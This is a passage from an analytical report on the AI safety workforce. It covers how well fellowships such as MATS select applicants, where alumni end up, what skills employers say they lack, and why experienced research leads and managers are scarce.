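| 60 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 19 |

The programme still chooses much better than chance. About 70% of the people it admits belong to the true top quarter of applicants, and an admitted applicant is eight times as likely as a rejected one to be among the best 60. A rejected applicant has only a 2.5% chance of being one of them, so rejection is some evidence about ability. It is weak evidence for someone who came close, because the next 60 people on the list include seven of the best 60, more than half as many as the first 60 do.

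The example also doesn't show how much those 48 people lose. Some will get into another programme, and some would do well without one.

MATS has evidence on whether a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used information from applications to predict how mentors later rated fellows in three cohorts. It explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Each cohort supplied only 55 to 67 fellows, and a regression with several predictors tends to overstate the correlation in a sample that small. But MATS could only study people it had admitted, who differ less from one another than the whole applicant pool does, and this lowers the correlation. So 0.5 is a reasonable guess, but MATS's data are too limited to give a precise figure. MATS concluded that ranking people within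 the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

Some of MATS's selection tools did worse. MATS (2026) found, across three cohorts, that applicants with high scores on a timed coding test were more likely to get in, but that the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly an artefact of selection, because applicants admitted with low coding scores presumably had other strengths. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared the main score used in 2026 with results on a separate work test designed by Anthropic, and found a correlation of 0.05 among 87 applicants. Selection may have affected this result too, because these applicants had already passed earlier stages.

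MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that fourteen people who had trained with one mentor, Neel Nanda, failed the central review, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. He may have seen ability that the central score missed, or he may have preferred people he had already taught.

Experienced researchers are not obviously better judges. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who revisited his early impressions of 60 junior researchers. His ratings had changed by an average of 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, and he had first rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". A meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found that, in hiring and university admissions, combining the evidence with a formula consistently predicts performance better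 than an expert's overall judgement does. This supports the scored review that MATS introduced in 2026, although mentors still make the final choice. MATS also warns against expecting large gains from a better process. Mentors' ratings of fellows hardly changed over four earlier cohorts, even when MATS began to centralise the review.

### What becomes of fellows

Kidd reports that 80% of the people who took part in MATS before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations or teams. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% were working in AI safety. Talos, a European governance fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83 people), and LASR Labs reports 90%.

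Clay warned that his figure was rough. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and was "eyeballing it a bit". The profiles included current participants. About 11% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship, which an observer could easily count as working in the field. He counted another 4.5% as working at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams.

The bigger problem is that Clay's LinkedIn data covers only some alumni, between a third and a half by his estimate. That implies the nine programmes had about 1,300 to 1,900 participants. If 80% of them worked in AI safety, that would be roughly 1,000 to 1,550 people. McAleese's figure for the entire field is 1,100 FTEs, many of whom never did a fellowship. The mismatch is probably both because McAleese missed a large part of the field and because people who left it are less likely to list a fellowship on LinkedIn. If none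 of the alumni outside the sample had stayed in the field, the share working in AI safety would be only 27 to 40%.

Surveys have a similar bias. MATS says its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey they based their claims on.

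Past placement rates are also a poor guide to 2026. If 80% of this year's 2,000 or more fellows took technical safety jobs, the workforce McAleese counted would gain at least 1,600 people and nearly quadruple in a year.

Even an accurate placement rate would not measure what fellowships add. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and such motivated people might well have entered the field another way.

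Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner. In an older survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. He also quoted the founder of Apollo Research, who says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Founders are the best answer to Thomas-Walters's second condition because they create jobs as well as taking one.

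In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Skills make a person more productive, while a résumé or reference mostly helps one candidate get ahead of another, though it also saves employers some of the work of assessing people.

Programmes could learn much more about their effect on careers by following the applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff, as Thomas-Walters proposes. If these applicants and the weakest admitted fellows are about equally able, any later difference between their careers is probably due to the programme. The comparison would need data from several programmes, because each has few people near its cutoff. It also would not measure the effect on the strongest fellows, whom ML4Good's commenter cares about most. Thomas-Walters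 answered that these fellows are the most likely to succeed without help.

### Whether to keep recruiting juniors

Some people in the field see the surplus as wasted talent. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) argues that repeated rejection leads motivated people to give up on AI safety entirely. Its author collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all advised applying again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, whose introductory courses many applicants to advanced fellowships have already taken. ML4Good, by contrast, has seven versions of its letter, including one for applicants who were nearly accepted and one for people better suited to another track. No one seems to have measured how many rejected applicants give up on AI safety for good.

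Most of the proposed remedies involve programmes referring strong rejected candidates to each other. Żurek suggests that programmes share lists of these candidates, or let those who narrowly missed a place skip the first round elsewhere. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for them, so that the next programme need not repeat the review. Because some programmes have unfilled places, these referrals could fill places as well as change who gets in.

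Others see the rejections as the normal result of high standards. MATS concluded from interviews with employers in late 2025 that organisations cannot risk hiring mistakes while supervision is so scarce. Kidd applies the same reasoning to fellowships, where a slightly worse choice wastes a top mentor's time. This justifies rejecting people who would need a lot of help, but only if the test used to reject them predicts who they are.

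The programmes keep expanding. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and still calls the problem talent-constrained. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship in April. One argument for recruiting more applicants is that a larger pool contains more exceptional people. In the example above, doubling the pool from 1,000 to 2,000 for the same 60 places raises the average admitted fellow's expected performance by about 0.14 standard deviations, provided the new applicants are as good as the old. It also adds 1,000 rejections. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 would improve the average by about 0.45 without any extra applicants, but nobody knows how to do that.

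The case for keeping the existing programmes is stronger than for attracting more people to them. Today's fellows are the main source of future mentors, and a few start organisations that employ others. But a general appeal for more junior researchers adds to the one group that is already plentiful. Thomas-Walters reads Żurek's review as evidence that junior researchers are the part of the workforce least likely to be scarce. Żurek still thinks new programmes would be valuable if they sought out more senior people or trained fellows for the jobs that employers struggle to fill.

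## What employers say they lack, and which technical skills are scarcest

Employers say they struggle most to find experienced people who can work without close supervision. At least four organisations, including MATS, have asked them about this since early 2024, and MATS has done so twice. The scarcest technical skill seems to be research taste, the ability to tell which research questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. Information security probably comes next, but the evidence for that is in job advertisements, and it hardly appears in recent surveys of AI safety employers.

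### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Much of the discussion uses three terms that MATS introduced. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) sorted people into three types by what they do best.

An iterator runs experiments quickly on an existing research agenda and uses each result to choose the next experiment. The main example was Ethan Perez, an empirical researcher who has worked on a wide range of projects. A connector creates new research directions by linking experiments to theory, as Paul Christiano has done. An amplifier makes other people more productive by managing them, running their projects or communicating their work. MATS describes its research managers as amplifiers, who guide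 and coordinate projects while fellows do the research.

Suppose a team suspects that AI models behave better when they can recognise a test. A connector would work out why this might happen and what evidence would rule out other explanations. An iterator would build the experiment, run it on several models and use each unexpected result to design the next run. An amplifier would keep the project on schedule, notice that another team had already built half the tools needed, and explain the result to policymakers.

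In 2024, safety teams at frontier AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also most wanted iterators, followed by machine-learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. Hardly anyone wanted another connector, since most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to carry them out.

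A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire. The lead author, yams, saw no conflict. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. But yams estimated that one manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more iterators and is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided the organisation can then find those iterators. An employer can therefore need many more iterators than managers and still gain most from hiring a manager next, and the 2024 ranking does not separate these two kinds of need.

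Another commenter compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. The gap is serious because a connector who founds an organisation creates jobs that no current employer would list as a vacancy.

### The expected move towards connectors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research held a second round of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He again focused on technical work and held fewer interviews on governance.

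Iterators were still the most in demand, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day work of running experiments. This forecast was new, as interviewees' predictions in 2024 had not pointed in any consistent direction. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Demand for amplifiers was growing too. Ryan Kidd of MATS, speaking on the podcast Into AI Safety about 18 months after the first report, called them the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

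The change may partly reflect a different definition of "connector". The connectors of 2024 linked experiments to theory, whereas Teichman's connectors "create entirely new research paradigms", which very few people in any field do. In a later comment, MATS said the companies now want a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least an iterator with "extreme research taste". The forecast therefore gives most researchers a reason to get better at choosing experiments, and a much weaker reason to give up experiments for theory.

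Teichman did not report how many organisations made up the majority. If it was 12 out of 23, and the 23 were a random sample of the 67 technical organisations on McAleese's list, the true share could be between about 35% and 69%. The real uncertainty is larger, because MATS chose whom to interview and some of the 23 were funders or worked on governance.

The premise that AI will do more of the iterators' work is better supported. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that publicly available models are quickly gaining abilities that matter for AI research. But cheaper experiments could lead organisations to run more of them, so they won't necessarily want fewer iterators.

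### Shortages outside technical research

Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours got different answers when they surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. They asked what sort of people the organisations planned to hire, how candidates could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the profiles employers had most trouble finding were all non-technical: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

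Technical skills may still be scarce. Several leaders thought that, except in technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a short course or fellowship to learn enough about AI. The answers also depend on who is hiring, since a think tank in Brussels may need a European citizen and an interpretability team usually does not.

*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports which skills 25 people at the forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, thought would be most valuable to recruit over the next five years. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated leadership and strategy highest, at 6.8 on average, and philosophical training lowest, at 3.0. Management, policy and media skills also scored high, while many technical skills scored lower.

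The same people estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for leaving a typical post empty. The average was about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. But the median value of the second-choice candidate for a junior post was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the full cost of employing someone. An employer in that position could reasonably reject the second choice, leave the post empty and still say that good junior candidates are scarce.

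These figures are weak evidence about AI safety. According to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary* (2024), the forum's 39 attendees led organisations that build the effective altruism community. The organisers chose them partly for their role in decisions about branding and funding. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later wrote that they had felt rushed. Rethink Priorities and a partner also emailed about 100 other organisations, but got only seven responses.

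For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers said they had most difficulty finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. Candidates could show this with a few impressive projects instead of years of experience. These employers had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so by Behar's definition some of their difficulty is a pay problem.

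| Survey | Date | Respondents | What they found scarce or most valuable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yams and colleagues | Early 2024 | 31 interviewees, mainly on technical work | Iterators, and amplifiers at growing organisations |
| Rethink Priorities | 2024 | 25 leaders in effective altruism | Leadership, strategy, management, policy and media skills |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | 38 leaders | Chiefs of staff, policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know about AI |
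| MATS Research | Late 2025 | 23 interviewees, mainly on technical work | Senior researchers who can supervise, and research taste |
| BlueDot | By spring 2026 | More than 10 hiring managers | People who can lead work independently |

The clearest change since 2024 is in reports of a shortage of senior staff. In 2024, MATS investigated the common claim that a lack of research leaders was holding the field back and found it only partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations. By late 2025, Teichman called the scarcity of people who can supervise others a major bottleneck for technical organisations in general. The shortage may not be specific to AI safety. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2025), produced for the British government, found that 35% of organisations had trouble filling AI jobs of any kind and that senior posts were particularly difficult to fill.

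### Which technical skills are scarcest

No published result compares all the main technical skills with one another, so any ranking of their scarcity is a judgement. On present evidence, research taste is the scarcest, followed by information security, work in large production codebases, and machine-learning engineering.

Someone with good research taste can decide, after an unexpected result, whether to repeat the experiment, change it or drop the project. They predict how a run will turn out before starting it, and already know how they will use the computers once it ends. Teichman called research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". Employers told him that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

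Employers have wanted research taste for several years. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) reported a particular shortage of technical researchers who could take on questions that had not yet been precisely defined. The main reason to doubt a shortage of research taste is that there is no agreed test for it. An interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks it may just disagree with the candidate about which questions matter, in which case the shortage is partly of people who share the employer's views.

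Information security ranks second because AI companies often advertise for it and few programmes in the field teach it. Security staff decide who can use which systems, watch for intrusions and respond to them. At AI companies, one of the main things to protect is the file of model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, because anyone who copies it can run the model. Smaller organisations have more ordinary needs. On Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the AI company Gray Swan advertised for an engineer to maintain security controls, manage monitoring tools and respond to incidents. The research organisation Epoch AI advertised there for someone to manage access, IT systems and practical security controls.

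Working in a large production codebase means changing software that many other people depend on. At a frontier AI company, an engineer might build a promising safety method into a model that millions of people use. The engineer has to find the right place for the change in unfamiliar code, get colleagues to review it, and check that reducing harmful answers has not made the model worse at programming or following instructions. According to MATS Research, people cannot learn this work outside the companies, and the companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ.

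Production experience is scarce among fellows, but not necessarily among software engineers. A company can move an experienced engineer to safety from another team, but a nonprofit has no such pool of engineers. MATS Research suggests giving fellows access to a shared computing cluster and a large codebase so they can practise working on code with many other people. That would help fellows compete for the jobs, but it would add little to the total number of people who can do them.

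Machine-learning engineers write the software that trains, runs and tests models. They build data pipelines, find out why training runs fail, and get experiments that work on small models to work on large ones. The member of Anthropic's interpretability team who disputed the 2024 ranking thought it undervalued these engineers, and said the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without them. However, universities, companies and training camps already produce many people with most of the necessary skills. yams and colleagues estimated that an outsider might need six months or more of further training, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a connector.

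AI tools are also changing what employers want from engineers. Teichman heard that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. If so, employers will value experienced engineers even more and the ability to write routine code less.

New laws could quickly increase the demand for people who can test models. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual audits of AI companies' compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff the auditors this would require. Employers' current vacancies do not include these jobs, because the organisations that would do much of the work are still small or do not exist.

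### How often AI companies advertise for security skills

Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board call for information security skills, according to Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which covers AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the board between March 2023 and March 2026. Żurek counted the skill tags that the board attaches to each job, and a job can have several. Of 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 (48.7%) had the security tag, while 39% had the software engineering tag and 37% had the research tag. Anthropic posted 253 of these jobs, but the share of its jobs with the security tag was similar, at 45.5%.

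Employers other than these six companies asked for security skills much less often. Of their 3,009 postings, 369 (12%) had the security tag, compared with 683 across the whole dataset. The six companies therefore account for 18% of all postings but 46% of those that require security skills.

80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, so it presumably leaves out most openings in sales and in making models more capable. The figure therefore does not show that half of all jobs at AI companies are in security. Some jobs listed under security may also have little to do with protecting models. For example, an OpenAI post under "information security" on the *Opportunities Board*, a separate site, includes measuring the behaviour of AI agents and guiding strategy for security products.

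Job advertisements also measure demand but not supply. A company could fill 100 advertised security jobs in a month and still be short of a research lead after a year of looking. Some postings cover several vacancies, and some employers post the same vacancy more than once, although Żurek thinks this makes little difference to the totals.

Employers did not mention security in the recent surveys, most likely because the respondents were researchers and leaders of research organisations, while AI companies have separate security teams that do their own hiring. Security experts were already in demand in 2023, when respondents to a survey cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* often named them as a particular need. Companies outside AI safety want the same people. Gizmodo's *There's at Least One Job That AI Isn't Killing* attributes the wider rush to hire security staff either to fear of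 AI-assisted hackers or, more probably, to the amount of insecure code that people have produced with AI.

In spring 2026, Żurek found very few programmes in the field that prepared people for AI security. By November, Larkin had listed M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Żurek warned that the value of such programmes depends on how much security work AI systems will soon be able to do themselves.

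### Whether employers hire the people they say they want

Most of the survey evidence comes from a few people. Żurek says that, outside the section on grantmaking, her review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on MATS, and on Kidd in particular. Kidd edited the 2024 MATS report and gave directional guidance for the 2025 one. The organisations that conduct the surveys also stand to gain from the results. MATS ended both of its reports with a request for donations, and BlueDot ended its article by recommending its own course. The findings could still be right, but agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be, especially since the same employers may have answered several surveys.

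Small samples are less of a problem here because the field is small. If the 38 leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey all ran different organisations on McAleese's lists, they would represent about a third of the 116 organisations. The way surveyors choose and question people probably causes more error. MATS kept its 2024 interviewees anonymous and published a "distilled consensus" instead of their answers, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees held a particular view.

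No one has properly checked whether the earlier predictions came true. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS Research said it had not explicitly assessed this but had a favourable impression. It proposed checking the newer report in two years, just after the expected move towards connectors. By then, MATS will have selected several more cohorts of fellows.

Employers may also misjudge their own needs. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline keeping up?* (2026) argued that inexperienced organisations cannot define what they need, so they write the wrong job requirements and screen candidates for the wrong qualities. If that is true, asking more employers the same question would not correct the error.

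Job advertisements partly contradict what employers say about seniority. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), most AI jobs on the board were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were for senior people. Yet employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire more senior people. They may fill senior posts through personal contacts, or not advertise jobs they do not expect to fill. The UK AI Security Institute's listings fit the surveys better. Of its eight listings in October 2026, four only invited expressions of interest, and at least three of the others had "lead" or "senior" in the title.

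Data on how long vacancies last could help to settle this. *The 11 hardest IT roles to fill in 2026* (2026), a CIO.com article, reports that employers fill specialist jobs, including some in security and machine-learning research, within weeks. It says that jobs combining deep knowledge of AI and programming with an understanding of the business stay open for six to nine months. If AI safety is similar, the scarce people may be those who combine two or three skills, and counting each skill separately would miss the shortage. However, a long-running advertisement does not always mean that a job is hard to fill. A job aggregator recorded METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) as active for 77 days, but an organisation that hires continuously may leave an advertisement up while it fills several posts.

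Pay would help to show whether an employer is short of people or just selective. In the wider economy, the premium for scarce technical skills is modest. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) cites research that found a premium of about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in the United Kingdom. In AI safety, METR offered between about $286,000 and $503,000 for its research post, while Gray Swan offered $95,000 to $145,000 for a security engineer and Epoch AI offered $125,000 to $155,000. The posts differ in seniority, so this does not prove that researchers are scarcer, but the two security salaries do not suggest that security staff are almost impossible to find. Comparable figures for security teams at frontier AI companies would be more informative, because those companies account for most of the advertised demand.

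General statistics on AI safety jobs are less useful. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that LinkedIn found a 91% rise in AI safety vacancies in a year. But the article uses the term broadly, for example to include child-safety policy at Google and enforcing usage rules at Anthropic. Most such jobs fall outside the AI safety workforce.

METR is the best-documented case of an employer with money that cannot find enough people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs and would ideally be many times larger, but that a shortage of talent limits its growth, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (August 2026). METR then had 35 staff, compared with the 31 FTEs McAleese had counted eleven months earlier. Its salaries of up to $503,000 come closer than most nonprofits' to meeting Behar's condition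 of competitive pay, but AI companies can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot. To tell whether METR lacks qualified applicants or loses them to those companies, one would need to know how many people passed its tests and how many of them declined an offer.

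## Why experienced research leads are scarce

At 26% growth a year, the technical workforce doubles about every three years, so about half of its members have been in it for less than three years. Experienced research leads would be a minority even if nobody left and every newcomer eventually became a good supervisor.

### The arithmetic of a young field

Suppose a field grows at a steady rate g and nobody leaves. Everyone who was in it T years ago is still there, and the field has since grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T. The share of people with at least T years in the field is therefore

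share = (1 + g)^−T

Between McAleese's two counts, the technical workforce grew 26% a year and the whole field grew 40% a year. At those rates, about 31% of technical workers and about 19% of the whole field would have five or more years of experience.

Departures lower the share of people with at least T years' experience. If a fraction d of people leaves each year, regardless of experience, and employers hire enough replacements for the field to keep growing at an annual rate g, that share becomes ((1 − d) / (1 + g))^T. It falls further if experienced people leave at a higher rate than newcomers, and less if they leave at a lower rate.

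People who bring experience from elsewhere raise the share of experienced people. If the previous formula gives a share s, and a fraction e of entrants arrive with experience as useful as T years in the field, the share becomes s + e(1 − s).

| People with five years' experience or the equivalent | 26% growth | 40% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody leaves | 31% | 19% |
| 10% leave each year | 19% | 11% |
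| Nobody leaves, 10% of entrants are experienced | 38% | 27% |
| 10% leave each year, 10% of entrants are experienced | 27% | 20% |

The 10% figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured either rate. Slower growth would also help. If the field grew 10% a year and nobody left, 62% of people would have at least five years of experience. But most people in AI safety want the field to grow faster.

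If 31% of people are experienced, each of them has about two less experienced colleagues, which is a normal load for a supervisor. The load becomes heavy when fellows are included. McAleese's 600 technical FTEs would include about 190 people with at least five years' experience and 410 with less. The technical fellows of 2026 could add the equivalent of another 500 to 625 full-time juniors, raising the ratio to about five juniors per experienced person. The five-year threshold is arbitrary, and if three years are enough, the ratio falls to about three. Both ratios understate the load on actual supervisors, because many experienced people don't supervise.

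### How many juniors one senior can supervise

In its late-2025 interviews, MATS Research found that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls, even when there is money to hire more. It didn't say how many, but the people who offered to mentor for MATS in winter 2024–25 asked for an average of 2.6 fellows each, which is a clue. They presumably had their own research to do, so a full-time manager could handle more.

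Some of the larger organisations clearly had the capacity to supervise more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Another research lead would not have raised the number of people they hired.

Remote, part-time mentoring has also proved easy to expand. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the SPAR programme, had only three staff in January 2026. It had focused on programmes that cost little for each additional participant, and SPAR has since quintupled in size and expects well over 500 mentees in a round. SPAR's growth shows that many people are willing to mentor juniors part-time. It is weaker evidence that the field could supervise 500 more employees, because an employer has to keep a new researcher productive full-time for years.

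### Learning judgement from people who have it

Research leads take a long time to train because they need research taste, which people seem to learn mainly from one another. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit launched in June 2026, argues that people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that AI models do not yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. Resolution suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

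If that is right, the shortage partly sustains itself, since the field needs research leads to train more of them. Employers also have a reason not to do this training, because an organisation that spends three years teaching a junior bears the whole cost, and another organisation can then hire that person. Resolution said that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the limits on spending the available money, and acknowledged that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It did not plan to take on researchers who still needed substantial mentorship. It called the likely effect on them unwelcome and asked for ideas, such as posts similar to a university postdoc.

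Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows that funding can be available before the people to hire with it. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and the need for computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution was approaching 30 staff and aimed to reach 40 to 80 within two years. But Resolution had formed around researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and had merged with Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Much of its early growth therefore moved experienced people within the field without adding to their number.

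### The pull of AI companies

Frontier AI companies attract many of the people who could lead research elsewhere. Resolution says it pays well above what is normal at nonprofits and universities, but will not match the companies' equity. The companies also attract researchers because they have the most capable models and can change how those models are trained.

Carlsmith (2025) described one such move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019 and came to lead a team that investigated how much was at stake in advanced AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. He is still part of the AI safety workforce as defined here, so moves like his make experienced people scarcer at nonprofits and funders without changing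 the total.

The loss is more serious when it also reduces the field's ability to train people. Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A professor who leaves also stops supervising doctoral students, some of whom would have become supervisors themselves.

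Some people move in the other direction. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and then co-founded Resolution. In July 2026 he and Kidd, now chief executive of MATS Research, argued that a unique leadership post at a nonprofit or government body can matter more than an additional senior post at an AI company.

How much a researcher adds by taking a post depends on who would otherwise take it. If a company with 40 safety researchers has two strong candidates for a senior job and one declines, it can hire the other and lose only the difference in their ability. If a nonprofit has only one suitable candidate for research director and that person declines, the post stays empty, and so may the five jobs the director would have supervised. The stronger of the company's two candidates could therefore still achieve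 more at the nonprofit.

Resolution advertised a post of this kind on Astral Codex Ten that summer. The chief operating officer, or operational co-founder, would work with Irving to set hiring priorities and divide money among research bets, and would lead the effort to raise about ten times as much funding. The advertisement's examples of suitable experience included expanding a research nonprofit from 20 people to 200. Very few people can have done that in AI safety, where the largest technical organisation McAleese listed had 50 FTEs.

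Resolution gives two further reasons for working outside the companies. It will be freer to raise the alarm in public if it finds only obstacles to alignment. It also thinks that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that someone who joins to try a different one may be drawn into more urgent work. But it concedes that joining a company would solve its problems with security, access to models and knowledge of how they are trained.

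Carlsmith's new job suggests that the type of employer matters less than how hard the post is to fill. Few people get to shape the written principles of a model that millions of people use, and no nonprofit could offer him that. Kidd and Irving also have a stake in the question, because both lead organisations that compete with the companies for staff. Irving was already Resolution's chief scientist when Reed (2026) interviewed him on 29 June. Their claim holds up despite this, because they claim only that a post at an organisation like theirs *can* matter more. That gives a senior researcher a reason to ask who the next candidate is before accepting an offer, but no general reason to prefer nonprofits.

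### Why research managers are hard to find

A research manager can take over the parts of supervision that do not require research taste. Suppose a research lead has six hours a week for supervision and each junior needs three of them, one to decide what to try next and two for planning, feedback on drafts and getting unstuck. Without help, the lead can supervise two juniors. If a research manager covers the latter two hours for each junior, the lead can supervise six.

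A good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher. *Advice for budding research managers*, written by someone after six months in the job, says that the most important quality is wanting to help other people and enjoying it. Wanting to do research is fine but not necessary, and people can learn project management and the basics of AI safety. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* (2026) describes failures that have little to do with scientific ability. Some managers schedule so many meetings that researchers have no time to concentrate, while others mean well but impose too much structure.

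Job advertisements are consistent with this. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years of experience in project management, people management, research, governance or mentoring, but not for an outstanding research record. *Open Position*, from CLR, an organisation that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, seeks someone to be the main regular support for researchers who have no line manager. Candidates must know enough to engage usefully with the researchers' work, but they do not need deep prior involvement.

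*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026), based on a conversation with Kidd, gives two reasons why these jobs are hard to fill despite their broad requirements. First, the work requires some familiarity with AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience, and few people have all three. Second, people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. The two reasons reinforce each other because fellowships teach the research mainly to people who want to be researchers, while most experienced project managers have never heard of the job.

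Weak incentives to lead also contribute to the shortage. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek observes that people in most companies and public offices compete for leadership because it brings more pay and status. In AI safety, leading an organisation often brings no more of either than technical research does, although it carries more risk and responsibility. She also points out that a researcher may fill an empty leadership post out of duty. The post then no longer looks vacant, but the organisation has lost a researcher and may not have gained a good leader.

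As with the employer surveys, most of the evidence that research managers are scarce comes from MATS, which employs many of them, although 80,000 Hours said other leaders had told it similar things. An older statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, quoted in a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, provides some independent support. In April 2024, the team expected management capacity to limit its growth, and it was having trouble filling the management role because it wanted someone with experience in a research or engineering environment. Nobody seems to have published how many people apply for research management jobs or how many applicants are good enough.

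### Whether employers overlook experienced outsiders

Another possible explanation is that there are many experienced people, but employers do not count them as senior. Job advertisements do favour experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 openings at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The senior titles include chief of staff and director, so the 46% does not measure demand for research leads. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. That is a low bar in most professions, but if the years must be in AI safety, about 60% of the workforce would not meet it, given growth of 26% a year.

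Organisations probably miss some outsiders because of how they judge candidates. MATS Research found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate directly, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. References from professors counted for little because, as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A physicist who has run a laboratory for 15 years may have excellent research judgement but know nobody whose opinion the employer trusts.

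Żurek describes the choice as one between juniors who share the field's aims and experienced people who do not. Some readers of her review thought the field was not looking hard enough, and objected to her statement that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community. One pointed to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation about 130 years old with chapters in every US state. Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to reach, since they have no common professional community and their job titles rarely mention field-building. In saying this she concedes much of the objection, because reaching them calls for better recruiting.

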